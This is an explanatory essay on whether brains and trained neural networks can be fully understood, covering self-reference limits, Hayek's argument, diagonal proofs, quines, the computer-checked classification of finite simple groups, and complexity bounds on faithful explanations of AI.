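# Does understanding a complex system require that it be simple? Limits on complete understanding and the value of partial understanding

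## What it would mean to understand a brain or a neural network

Neuroscientists and philosophers have long asked whether people can ever fully understand the human brain. A popular saying gives a discouraging answer: "If the human brain were so simple that we could understand it ..." More recently, researchers have begun to ask the same question about artificial neural networks, the trained computer systems that recognise images, play board games and run chatbots.

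The earliest printing of the quotation identified in O'Toole's *Modern Adage* (2016) is in *The Biological Origin of Human Values*, a 1977 book by George Edgin Pugh, where it heads a chapter on the mysteries of the mind and is attributed to Emerson M. Pugh. In a footnote, George Pugh says he got the quotation from his father around 1938, a date he was recalling some forty years later. His father, Emerson Martindale Pugh (1896–1981), was a physicist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, and his obituary in Physics Today (1982) deals mostly with his measurements on magnetic metals. Quotation websites often name the wrong man. For example, Quotewise's *If the human brain were so simple that we could understand it* credits Emerson W. Pugh, an IBM engineer and another of the physicist's sons, who was born in 1929 and would have been about nine in 1938. By 1980 writers were also crediting the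 biologist Lyall Watson, and Today in Science History's *Emerson M. Pugh Quotes* adds Pat Bahn and Ian Stewart.

George Pugh tried to explain the brain despite his father's remark. His book presents the brain as a "value-driven decision system", which Pugh (1979) describes as the same basic design that computerised decision systems use. This account leaves out nearly everything about the brain's cells, so whether it counts as understanding the brain depends on what "understanding" means.

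### Two claims in one saying

The saying conflates a claim about capacity with a claim about explanations. The capacity claim is that a mind cannot contain a full model of something as complex as itself. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued for this in detail, and neuroscientists still bring it up. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Will we ever understand the brain?* (2025), which collects twelve researchers' answers, Pieter Goltstein's first thought was the philosophical argument that no system can fully describe itself from within. The claim about explanations is that an explanation must be simple enough for a person to hold in mind.

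Emily Murphy, a law professor who also answered the question, doubted that any single brain could understand something so complex, and asked how people could express their shared knowledge in a form that someone could comprehend. A thousand researchers with libraries and computers have far more capacity than one brain, so pooling their work may overcome the limit on what a single mind can contain, but they would still need an explanation that a person can follow.

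Board games show that understanding can require a short explanation even when no mind has to model itself. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that there are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found anything similar for Go. However many rules an instruction book gives, the rules it leaves out would still improve a player's game a good deal. The capacity claim doesn't rule out understanding a program that plays Go, since the program does far less than a human brain, but the explanation may still be too long to understand.

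### Senses of "complex"

Both claims depend on how complex the brain is, but "complex" has no settled meaning. Ladyman, Lambert and Wiesner (2011), in *What is a complex system?*, reviewed attempts to define a complex system and found no concise definition, let alone one that all disciplines accept. When asking whether a system can be understood, it helps to distinguish the number of its parts, the length of its shortest description, and the dependence between its parts.

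Counting parts is the crudest measure of complexity. Standish (2008) notes in *Concept and Definition of Complexity* that this measure makes a car more complex than a bicycle, which seems right. But a pile of sand has an enormous number of parts and is not very complex, because the grains are much alike and their order makes no difference. Counting only the different kinds of part doesn't work either, because it would make a shopping list as complex as a Shakespeare play, since both use the same 26 letters.

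The car differs from the sand pile in how much someone would have to write down to specify it. The sand needs only "grains of sand" and a number, while the car needs a book of blueprints. Mathematicians formalise this idea as Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that reproduces an object exactly. By this measure, a random string of letters is as complex as a string of its length can be, because no program shorter than the string will reproduce it, yet to a human reader one jumble looks much like the next. Gell-Mann and Lloyd therefore prefer "effective complexity", the length of a highly compressed description of a thing's regularities, with the random and incidental features left out. However, someone has to decide which features are incidental. Standish makes the general point that two observers who categorise a system differently will also disagree about how complex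 it is.

Dependence between parts is the sense of "complex" closest to the word's origin, the Latin *plexus*, "interwoven". According to *Complexity* (2010), the elements of such a system interact in ways that make their behaviour hard to separate. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) roughly defined a complex system as a large number of parts that interact "in a nonsimple way". Even someone who knows the properties of the parts and the laws of their interaction will find it hard to infer what the whole will do. Simon meant this as a practical difficulty, so a scientist can believe that everything a brain does follows from its cells and still have to study the brain as a whole.

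A thing can be complex in one of these senses and simple in another. In a long line of falling dominoes, every piece depends on the one before it, but one sentence can describe them all. A random string needs a very long description, even though its letters don't depend on one another. Each kind of complexity causes a different problem. A long description overloads memory. The usual remedy is to give each specialist one piece and add up the results, but that fails when the pieces depend strongly on one another. The brain is complex in all these senses.

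### Senses of "understand"

The meaning of "understand" is also unsettled. Cashin-Garbutt (2022), in *What does it mean to understand the brain?*, collected differing answers from nine neuroscientists. Some wanted to predict what a brain will do, some to repair it or treat its diseases, some to explain step by step how it produces behaviour, and some to build one. An article in Massive Science attributes part of the disagreement to profession, since engineers understand a thing when they can build it and physicists when a mathematical model predicts it.

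Prediction is the easiest of these to test, but it can succeed without explanation. Zahid Padamsey, one of the neuroscientists who replied to Cashin-Garbutt, imagined a supercomputer that simulates every atom in a brain. The simulation would show how the brain responds in any given condition, but Padamsey thought "we wouldn't understand anything" because the model would have far too many parameters. For Padamsey, understanding means predicting with as few parameters as possible.

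In *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2026) describes an experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues. They simulated tens of millions of planetary orbits from Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind current chatbots, on the results. The network predicted the planets' future positions very accurately. But when the team trained it further to predict the gravitational forces behind the orbits, its answers implied different laws of gravity for different subsets of the data. The network had learned rules of thumb that worked for the solar systems in its training data rather than a general law.

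The mismatch also occurs in models of brain data. Nautilus reported a 2020 study in which Tatiana Engel and Mikhail Genkin tested flexible models on artificial data, so that they knew the process that had generated it. Some of the models that predicted best were the furthest from that process.

Explaining why something happens requires knowing what would change if someone intervened. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on what neuroscience and machine learning borrow from each other, illustrates this with L-DOPA, a drug that eases Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine levels in the brain. The drug can also cause headaches, so a program could learn to predict from a patient's headaches that their Parkinson's symptoms will improve, and it might often be right. But if a doctor treated the headaches with a painkiller, the prediction would fail, because dopamine causes the improvement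 and the symptoms would still get better.

Some researchers care more about improving the brain than explaining it. Ben Hayden told Cashin-Garbutt that if an intervention makes addiction or depression 2% less of a burden for a tenth of the population, it hardly matters whether anyone understands the brain. Joe Paton's test of understanding was whether people can build a brain, leaving out biological detail where they can. Arjun Bharioke told the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre that a replica would not be enough, and that he would rather be able to look at a group of neurons and make a good guess about what each will do. Neural networks support Bharioke's view, because engineers routinely build them without being able to explain how the finished network works.

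### Complete, partial and useful understanding

How much someone understands is separate from which of these abilities they have. The driver of a car, for example, knows that it slows when they press the brake pedal and starts badly on cold mornings, which is enough to get to work. A mechanic knows the parts and which symptoms go with which faults, and can repair the car without necessarily knowing why the cylinders are the size they are. The engine's designer can explain their size and predict how a different size would change power and fuel use. But even the designer cannot predict which day this particular engine will fail, or exactly how the burning fuel will swirl on the next stroke.

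Complete understanding would be an account from which someone could work out everything the car does. Everyone in the example instead has partial understanding, an account that covers only some of a system's behaviours, parts or levels, or covers them only approximately. Each also has useful understanding, which is partial understanding good enough to predict, change or repair the system for a stated purpose. The purpose is essential to the definition because a driver at the roadside is better off with the mechanic, although the designer may know more about engines.

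Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist, made much the same distinction for the brain in his answer to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre. He put the chance of a complete understanding, with nothing left underspecified, at essentially zero. He would be content with a coarse and somewhat inaccurate model if it gave good enough predictions, or "mostly effective therapies when something goes wrong", and he did not expect most progress in psychiatry to depend on the molecular details of a particular synapse. Murphy gave an example of useful partial understanding that already exists. Doctors and lawyers know that life depends on certain functions of the brain stem and that their irreversible loss means death. This is enough to define death, though it does not explain consciousness.

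Most of the twelve researchers thought complete understanding might never be achieved. Their short answers to an interview question show what people in the field expect, not what is possible.

### What a neural network is

When we fail to understand a brain, it is hard to tell whether the cause is its complexity or our inability to measure enough of it. Researchers who have an artificial neural network can measure every part of it, so it is a better test of whether complexity itself prevents understanding.

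A neural network consists of many small units called neurons, usually arranged in layers, each passing numbers to the next. Every connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one neuron affects another. Suppose a neuron receives the inputs 3 and 4 through connections with weights 2 and −1. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the products to get 2 × 3 + (−1) × 4 = 2. It then applies a simple rule, such as replacing any negative total with zero, and the result is its activation for those inputs. The first layer takes in the data, such as the brightness of each dot in a photograph, and the last layer gives the answer, such as a score for "cat" and a score for "dog".

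A training program sets the weights, typically starting from random values, and nobody chooses them by hand. The program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and calculates for each weight whether a small increase or decrease would shrink the error. It then shifts each weight slightly in the better direction and repeats the process with more examples. For the language models behind chatbots, the examples are stretches of text and the basic task is to predict what comes next.

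Lillicrap and Kording observe that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. The extra information comes from the examples it is trained on. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and the people holding them tend to be children or clowns. No short formula yields facts like these, and a network that has to recognise thousands of kinds of object learns a great many of them and stores them across its weights.

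Anyone with a copy of the network can read every weight, record every activation and run any experiment. The list of weights literally meets the definition of complete understanding, since a computer can use it to work out everything the network will do. But no person can follow an account that long, which is also the problem with Padamsey's hypothetical atom-by-atom brain. Reading the list piece by piece does not help much, because the value of a single weight, such as 0.37, doesn't show what it contributes, which depends on thousands of other weights. Lillicrap and Kording wrote that neither they nor anyone they knew could explain how such a network distinguishes a cat from a dog, beyond pointing to the weights and the arithmetic.

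Researchers can do several of the things people mean by "understanding" a neural network. They can run it to find out what it does with a particular input, change its behaviour with more training, and build another from the same code. Lillicrap and Kording argue that the training recipe is what people understand best, and what is most worth knowing for anyone who wants to make changes. The recipe is much less help to someone who wants to know why a finished model gave a certain answer, or what it will do in a situation nobody has tried. This problem has persisted since 2019. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, says that how and why current models gain new capabilities is often hard to predict, even for their developers.

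Interpretability research tries to explain what goes on inside trained models. Earlier work mostly looked for relations between inputs and outputs, such as why a system refused one person a loan and not another. Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify a network's components and how they work together. The Transmitter traces the ambition of mechanistic interpretability to a 2020 article in which Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and his colleagues asked what would happen if researchers seriously studied single neurons and even single weights, and spent thousands of hours tracing the connections between them.

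## Whether a part can hold a full model of the whole

The capacity claim is that no mind can hold a full model of itself. Whether it is true depends on what the model has to include and who has to hold it. The claim sounds like common sense because a box can't hold another box of the same size, but a map can show the whole of the country it lies in, and a computer can store a complete list of its own parts.

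### Hayek's argument

Hayek gives the most detailed defence of the claim in *The Sensory Order* (1952), a book about how the brain produces sensations. He treats the nervous system as an apparatus for classifying stimuli. Whether two stimuli seem alike or different to a person depends on whether they set off the same further impulses in the brain. He treats explanation as a more elaborate form of classifying, in which the brain combines classes it already has into a model. With a good model, a person can say which parts of a situation produced a result, and how the result would change if one of those parts were different.

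In the last chapter, Hayek uses this theory to argue that self-knowledge has a limit. To explain an object, a brain has to classify it, and anything that classifies must have a more complex structure than the objects it classifies. Nothing is more complex than itself, so no brain can fully explain its own workings or those of an equally complex brain. A more complex brain might explain ours but could not fully explain itself.

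Hayek's argument depends mainly on the premise that a classifier must be more complex than the objects it classifies. He measures an object's complexity by the number of headings under which it is classified, and the classifier's complexity by the number of different classes to which it can respond. Suppose a machine sorts parcels by ten yes-or-no properties, such as whether a parcel is heavy and whether it is fragile. Each parcel falls under ten headings, but the properties can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and the machine needs a different response to each combination. One of Hayek's own examples is a machine that sorts objects by length. Each object has only one length, but the machine must respond differently to many lengths. Another is a calculating machine whose highest figure is 999,999,999. There are 500,000,000 pairs of different numbers that add up to that figure alone, so the number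 of different calculations the machine can do is far greater than the highest number it can show.

Hayek measures the complexity of the object and the apparatus inconsistently. The parcel sorter needs only ten detectors, one for each property, because ten two-way detectors have 1,024 combined settings. Its ten detectors match a parcel's ten properties, and its 1,024 possible responses match the 1,024 possible kinds of parcel. The machine comes out as more complex only when we compare its whole range of responses with a single parcel.

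Hayek's argument is stronger when the apparatus has to classify other classifiers. Three yes-or-no properties give eight kinds of object, and so 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for which kinds to accept. A machine that follows one of these rules needs only two responses, but an apparatus that can tell all the rules apart needs 256. This gap grows very quickly as the number of properties rises. But understanding one brain doesn't require being able to tell it apart from every other possible brain.

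Hayek wanted this conclusion to answer behaviourists and others who hoped to replace all talk of beliefs and purposes with physical descriptions. Lewis, in *Ontology and the History of Economic Thought*, traces the argument to a 1943 essay against them. *The Sensory Order* concludes that people will never be able to replace such talk, even for a single mental process. Each process is defined by its relations to all the others, so a full explanation of one would have to explain them all. Lewis calls this argument "computational" because it depends on the limits of what the brain can work out, and it would not apply to a mind with more capacity.

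The conclusion also allows for a good deal of understanding. Hayek distinguished a detailed explanation from an "explanation of the principle", which covers only what all members of a class have in common. Someone can know how clockwork turns a pair of hands at a constant speed without knowing where the hands of a particular clock will be at noon. Physicists may know exactly how waves form and travel, yet will probably never predict the shape of the wave at one spot in the ocean at one moment. Hayek thought people could explain the mind in this way, and offered the book as a sketch of such an explanation. The two kinds of explanation differ in degree, since adding detail to a model brings it closer to a particular case and narrows the range of cases it fits.

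### Counting states

A simpler argument only counts states. A bit has two settings, so a system of ten bits has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. Suppose six of those bits form a memory meant to record the state of the whole system, including the memory itself. Six bits have only 2⁶ = 64 states, so each record must stand for an average of 16 system states (1,024 ÷ 64). A person who read the memory could narrow the system's state down to about 16 possibilities but could not tell which was correct.

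A bigger memory doesn't help if it is still part of the system. Adding four bits gives the memory 1,024 states, but the system then has fourteen bits and 16,384 states, so each record still stands for 16 system states. In *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) reach a similar conclusion from a general model of physical interactions. They prove a theorem that severely limits how far a system can observe, represent and control itself, and they show that giving more of these abilities to a component that monitors the rest does not overcome this limit, even in principle.

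The philosopher of physics Thomas Breuer proved the best-known result of this kind. *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (Breuer 1995) shows that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The theorem holds in classical and quantum physics, whether the system develops by fixed laws or partly by chance. For the classical case, *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) gives the same reason as the ten-bit example. The observer has fewer degrees of freedom, or independent ways of varying, than the whole system, so at least two states of the whole must leave the observer in exactly the same condition, and the observer cannot tell them apart.

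Breuer's theorem assumes very little: the observer is part of the system but not all of it, and what the observer knows is reflected in the observer's own state. Better instruments inside the system would not change the result, but an observer outside it would not face the same limit. *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem* (Mayburov, 2004) describes a case from quantum physics in which an observer measures an object and becomes correlated with it. An outside observer can measure that correlation by examining the first observer and the object together, but the inside observer has no direct access to it.

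The counting argument rules out only a record that would be right in every conceivable state of the system. In the ten-bit system, the memory can record the four bits outside it with two bits to spare. If four of the memory bits always copy those four, the system only ever reaches 64 of its 1,024 states, and each of the 64 has its own record. The argument therefore has less force the more regular the system is.

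It also doesn't matter much that a record stands for 16 states if the differences between them are unimportant. A thermometer reading stands for an enormous number of arrangements of molecules, but a cook roasting meat doesn't need to know which one is present. Replacing many detailed states with one summary state is called coarse-graining. It gives up complete understanding but may keep everything a given purpose requires.

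### Forecasts that a system can read

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even a machine that obeys classical physics cannot predict all of its own future. To calculate what it will do next, the machine needs full information about its present state. But taking in that information changes its state, so the information is always slightly out of date.

Donald MacKay, a British physicist who turned to the study of the brain, applied similar reasoning to people. Imagine a scientist who knows everything about a customer's brain and writes down whether the customer will order tea or coffee. If the paper stays in a drawer, the forecast may well be right. But if the customer reads it, their brain changes, and the forecast was based on their brain before that change. The scientist can try to allow for the effect of reading. MacKay replied that the adjusted forecast would be accurate only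 if the customer believed it, so the customer would not be wrong to disbelieve it.

The problem is worse if the customer always orders coffee after reading a forecast of "tea" and tea after reading a forecast of "coffee". Neither forecast can then be right. More information about the customer's brain wouldn't help, because the scientist could know exactly how the customer would react to each forecast and still have no correct one to give.

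The diagonal argument extends this from one scientist to every possible method of forecasting. Each forecasting program has a number, and a machine, D, takes one of these numbers as its input. When the input is 2, D runs program 2 to forecast whether D will answer "yes" or "no" to that input, then gives the opposite answer. D does the same for every other number. The table shows invented forecasts for the first three programs.

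| | D receives 1 | D receives 2 | D receives 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast by program 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Forecast by program 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Forecast by program 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| What D answers | no | yes | no |

D's answers reverse the diagonal entries, shown in bold. Program 1 is therefore wrong about the first column, program 2 about the second and program 3 about the third. However many programs the list contains, each fails on at least one question about D. A program that never produces a forecast also fails, and leaves D waiting forever. In 1936 Alan Turing used the same kind of step to prove that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop.

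*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) extends this reasoning from programs to physical devices that observe, predict or remember. In each case, someone sets the device up, and its later state answers a yes-or-no question about the universe. The physicist David Wolpert's crucial assumption is that the device is itself part of that universe. From this he derives limits on what any such device can correctly infer. The limits don't depend on the laws of physics, so they require neither chaos nor quantum uncertainty, and they would apply even to a device more powerful than any computer. Pierre-Simon Laplace had imagined an intellect, later known as Laplace's demon, that knows the present completely and works out the whole future from it. Wolpert concludes that "in a limited sense" Laplace was wrong.

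Wolpert came back to the demon in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), with a question about its own answer that it can't answer correctly. Suppose someone asks the demon whether it will be thinking "no" at the moment it replies. If it thinks "yes", it isn't thinking "no", so the answer is wrong. If it thinks "no", the correct answer was "yes". Laplace couldn't solve this by building a second demon to handle the questions the first gets wrong and an overseer to choose which demon should answer, because Laplace and all the demons together make up one larger device, and there is a similar question that this device can't answer correctly.

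Observation has a similar limit. In *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, Aerts (2005) proves that no observer can perfectly observe its own state. An observer is perfect for a property if it correctly answers whether the observed thing has that property, whatever state the thing is in. Assuming that the observer can also swap the roles of "yes" and "no", Aerts uses a diagonal argument to construct a property that the observer definitely has or definitely lacks but cannot perfectly observe.

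These proofs all show that for each forecaster or observer, there is some question it cannot answer correctly. They don't show that such questions are common or that anyone would want to ask them. A demon that cannot predict whether it is about to think "no" might still predict every eclipse and most of its own behaviour.

A forecast can also be right after people have read it, provided that they don't simply do the opposite. Suppose a museum publishes a forecast of its visitor numbers, and some people stay away when they expect a crowd, so that the number who come is 90 minus half the forecast. A forecast of 80 would bring only 50 visitors, but a forecast of 60 would bring 60, so the museum can publish 60 and be right even if everyone has read it. The diagonal argument works because D has only two possible answers and always picks the one that the program did not forecast.

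### Programs that contain their own description

It would be natural to conclude that a system cannot contain a complete description of itself. Programmers know that it can, because they write programs, called quines after the philosopher W. V. Quine, that print their own full text. Here is one in the programming language Python:

`s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)`

The text between the quotation marks is a template with a gap, marked `%r`. The last instruction fills the gap with a copy of the template, including the quotation marks, and prints the result, which matches the line above exactly. The program uses the template twice, once as a pattern to fill in and once as the text that fills it, so it doesn't have to contain a full copy of itself, which would contain another copy, and so on without end.

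Quines are a special case of the recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. Roughly, for any task a program can carry out on the text of programs, some program carries out that task on its own text. So a program can count its own characters, search itself for mistakes, or simulate what it would do with a different input.

None of this conflicts with the counting argument, because a program's text is different from its state. The text stays the same while the program runs. The state includes everything in the computer's memory at a given moment, such as how many characters the program has printed so far. In the ten-bit system, the text corresponds to the rules for how the bits change, which might fit into a sentence, and the state is the current setting of all ten bits. A system can hold a complete account of its own rules, but it cannot hold a record that always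 captures its complete current state.

The nearest thing a brain has to a text would be a wiring diagram of all its cells and connections. Kleene's theorem doesn't show that a brain has room for such a diagram. Memorising the diagram would also make it out of date, because people learn partly by changing the connections in their brains. A quine avoids this problem because its author has arranged the text so that the copy and the original agree. Nobody knows how to arrange a brain that way, but logic doesn't rule it out.

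Having its own text does not enable a program to forecast itself reliably, and the program can even use that text to make forecasts of its behavior wrong. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can obtain its own text, run any forecasting program on it, and then do something other than what was forecast.

In logic, too, a language can describe some things about itself but not others. *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (2016) quotes the logician Kurt Gödel, who thought that no language could fully describe itself because it cannot define which of its own sentences are true. A sufficiently rich language can still state its own grammar, much as a quine can print its own text.

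A complete self-description may also explain very little. The Python program reproduces every character of itself but doesn't explain what the characters do, so a person who doesn't know Python would learn little from the output.

### Who counts as "we"

The arguments so far treat the mind as a system working alone. But the saying is about whether "we" can understand the brain, and people have been extending their minds with writing for thousands of years. In the ten-bit example, a 1,024-page notebook outside the system would have a page for every state. Nobody has recorded the full state of the larger system that includes the notebook, but understanding the original ten bits doesn't require that record.

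Hayek accepted this point, writing that the limit applies only when the human brain is itself the instrument of classification. People who knew the principle on which the brain works might be able to build a machine that fully reproduces its action and predicts what it will do in different circumstances. Hayek compared this to building a calculating machine that solves problems nobody has solved before. Its designers know that the results will fit the principles they built in, but they can't say beforehand what the results will be. On this view, people could use a machine to predict what the brain will do without having the explanation in their own heads.

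Mathematics provides a real case of this. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into building blocks called simple groups. The classification of finite simple groups lists all of these blocks, which consist of several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The list is short enough to print on a poster. The proof that it is complete takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

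Mathematicians divided the work of this proof much as researchers might divide the work of understanding a brain. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker (2026) study its history as possibly the first instance of a new, large-scale kind of mathematics, and ask what part trust and consensus played in it. Four specialists eventually wrote a 350-page overview of the proof, which Scientific American called "the short version".

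In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a fully computer-checked version of the proof. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote it in 24 days in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. As *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales 2026) explains, a proof of this kind goes down to the foundations, and software checks every step against the basic rules of logic. The new version has 43.1 million lines, or nearly 2,900 for each page of the original. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take more than four years.

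The work turned up mistakes that human readers had missed or left uncorrected. Most were minor, such as errors in tables, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a problem in a published argument for that theorem, and their proof takes a different route. Experts had reached the correct classification through a proof with a faulty step, and it took a machine to check the whole proof one logical step at a time.

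Even when a computer has checked a proof, people still need to trust one another, and to read. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, warns that Lean can confirm a proof without confirming that the theorem means what people think it means. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If the person writing it in Lean forgets to exclude zero, the statement becomes false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would still accept the statement as meaningful, though not a proof of it, but an error that left the statement true could pass unnoticed.

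The file that states the theorem about finite simple groups draws on more than 250,000 lines of other code, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that matter. The post's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. According to Xena, by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

Who understands the proof? The philosopher John Hardwig discussed a related question in the 1980s in his work on epistemic dependence, which is people's reliance on others for much of what they know. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. Hardwig argued that a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, if they have good reason to think that other people have that evidence. Otherwise,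 he suggested, we may have to say that the group knows the result but no individual member does.

This is a good account of how people know that the classification is true. A mathematician who has never read any of the 15,000 pages can look up the list and rely on it. That is useful understanding, and it passes easily from one person to another. Understanding why the list is complete is harder to pass on. Someone can use a step taken on trust without being able to say why it holds. If every reader takes most of the steps on trust, the readers may together understand every step without any one of them understanding the whole proof. The 350-page overview reflects a fuller understanding than most mathematicians have, but still a partial one.

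How people produce a computer-checked proof may affect how much of it they understand. Filippo Nuccio, a maintainer of Lean's main mathematical library, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026) that writing such proofs by hand is a way of understanding the mathematics. An author usually can't copy the argument from a textbook, because it may be needlessly specific, bury its main idea in long calculations, or repeat a pattern without naming it. The author must first work out what the definitions and statements should be in Lean. When AI agents do most of this, people get the certainty but less practice thinking the argument through. Axiom's staff and the experts they consulted must still have learned a good deal, since the project exposed flaws in the old argument and produced a new result in group theory.

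### Observers outside the system

People who study a trained neural network are not parts of it, so the self-reference arguments do not apply to them directly. They can copy every weight and activation to a disk outside the network, so each state has its own record. They can also forecast the network's answer to a question by running a copy, without giving the original the copy's output. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, but a copy that uses the same random numbers should choose the same words.

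Wolpert's theorem still applies to the researchers and their computers, because they belong to the same universe as the network. But the question it proves they cannot answer is about their own answers, so the theorem gives them no reason to think that any particular fact about the network is unknowable to them.

An observer is not always fully separate from the system it studies. If researchers publish a forecast of what a chatbot will do, the chatbot may encounter it on the web or in later training, and could then react to it as MacKay's customer does. Researchers also use AI models to describe individual neurons in other models. The describing model is an outside observer unless it is working on a copy of itself. Even then, it can examine a stored record of past activations, which doesn't change while the model reads it.

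A person studying a network from outside can therefore store a full record of it and forecast its behavior without the forecast changing that behavior. But an exact explanation may still be too long for that person to understand.

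## Whether an exact explanation can be shorter than the system

An exact explanation can be far shorter than the thing it explains. A printed list of the even numbers up to a billion would fill thousands of books, but the phrase "the even numbers up to a billion" describes it completely. An argument that a brain or a large neural network can't be understood exactly should therefore claim that even its shortest exact description is too long for a person to follow.

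### The shortest exact description

Kolmogorov complexity gives a precise measure of how short an exact description of a system can be. If f is the input-output behaviour of a system such as a neural network, K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program that gives the system's output for every possible input. K(f) depends on the programming language, but adding a translator lets a program written in one language run in another. Switching languages therefore changes K(f) by at most the length of the translator, which doesn't depend on f.

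Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a second function, g, which approximates f and is simple enough for people to interpret. Rao's complexity gap theorem is that if K(g) is less than K(f), then g gives a different output from f on at least one input. The proof takes three lines:

1. Suppose that g gives the same output as f on every input.
2. Then the shortest program for g also computes f, so K(f) is no greater than K(g).
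3. That contradicts the assumption that K(g) is less than K(f), so g and f must differ somewhere.

This follows almost directly from the definition. K depends on what a function does, not on how it is written, so two functions that always agree are the same function and have the same K. (Rao's statement includes a small constant margin, which the proof doesn't need if both complexities are measured in the same language.) The theorem doesn't show how many inputs the two functions differ on or whether those inputs matter. It also doesn't apply to explanations that produce no outputs, such as a physicist's general account of how waves form.

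Suppose a courier charges one base price for 10,000 postcodes and adds a surcharge for 300 of them. If those 300 are exactly the postcodes that begin with "IS", one sentence can give the whole price list. If they follow no pattern, any exact description has to specify which 300 they are, which takes about 1,900 bits. "The price is the same everywhere" is much shorter but is wrong for 300 postcodes.

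Nobody has a general method for finding K(f). Finding a short program shows that K(f) is no greater than that program's length, but there may be a shorter one. Counting shows that most strings have no short program. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter than a string of n bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can shrink by that much. Yet the mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that any formal system of proof has a limit, L, such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above L. Otherwise, a short program could search through all possible proofs, find one showing that some string has a complexity above L, and print that string. If L were larger than the length of the search program, the string would have a program shorter than L, which contradicts the proof.

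*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that L is often no more than a few thousand, while leading AI models encode terabytes of information. So researchers may have good reason to believe that a particular network has no short exact description, but they should not expect to prove it.

### A bound on faithful explanations

Rao's theorem compares an explanation with the model. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, compare it with the task. They measure an AI system's performance by its log-loss, which depends on the probability the system gave to the right answer. A probability of 1/8 means a log-loss of 3 bits, because 1/8 is 2⁻³, and certainty means a log-loss of zero. They call an explanation of the system's behaviour on a question completely faithful if a fixed interpreting program can use it to calculate, as precisely as anyone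 likes, the probability that the system gives to each possible answer. Apart from some small terms, their inequality is:

average log-loss + average length of the explanation ≥ average complexity of the right answer, given the question

The proof turns the explanation into part of a program that outputs the right answer. Once the interpreting program has the probabilities, it can use a standard code that assigns shorter codewords to likelier answers. The codeword for the right answer is about as long as the log-loss. The explanation and the codeword are together enough to reproduce the right answer, so their combined length can't be much less than that of the shortest program that does so. Suppose the right answer has a complexity of 10,000 bits and the system's log-loss on it is 3,000 bits. The explanation must then supply about 7,000 bits, or 1,000 characters at seven bits each.

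Suzuki and Wang conclude that four conditions can't all hold:

- the right answers are complex
- the AI system performs well
- people can interpret the explanation
- the explanation is completely faithful

They require an explanation to be short rather than interpretable by people, which is fair in a proof of impossibility because nobody can interpret an explanation that is too long to read. They estimate that a person reading day and night could get through about 4 billion bits a year. A language model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes up 28 billion bits even at four bits per parameter, so reading it would take about seven years.

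People can't make the world simpler, and they rarely want worse performance or unreadable explanations. Suzuki and Wang therefore advise giving up complete faithfulness in most applications and explaining only the behaviour that matters for the purpose. The exception is where people can accept a simpler, weaker system, which may have an explanation that is both short and exact. Suzuki and Wang also want regulators to assume that explanations will always be incomplete.

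For a single reply, the inequality doesn't require a very long explanation in practice. A program can always produce a reply by quoting it in full, so the reply's complexity never exceeds its length by more than a constant. A reply of 3,000 characters, about a page, has at most about 21,000 bits, and the inequality can't require an explanation much longer than that. If a system always gives the same reply to a question, the reply itself, with a note that the system gives it every time, meets the definition of a completely faithful explanation, but it wouldn't help someone who wanted to know why the system gave it. Suzuki and Wang extend their result to explanations that cover every question, arguing that such an explanation must be at least as long as the one for any single question, up to a constant. This still requires an explanation no longer than about the length of the longest reply.

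The inequality can give a stronger bound when it is applied to a large batch of questions. Suppose someone asks a system for the birth dates of a million people. If the dates are spread evenly over a century, each takes about 15 bits to specify, and knowing some of them doesn't help with the rest, so the whole batch of answers has a complexity of about 15 million bits. A system that gets them all right has a log-loss near zero, so an exact explanation that covers them all needs nearly 2 megabytes. But if the questions are a million multiplication problems, one short program produces all the answers, and the minimum length is little more for a million problems than for one. The required length grows with the batch only until it reaches the complexity of the rule or table that links the questions to the right answers.

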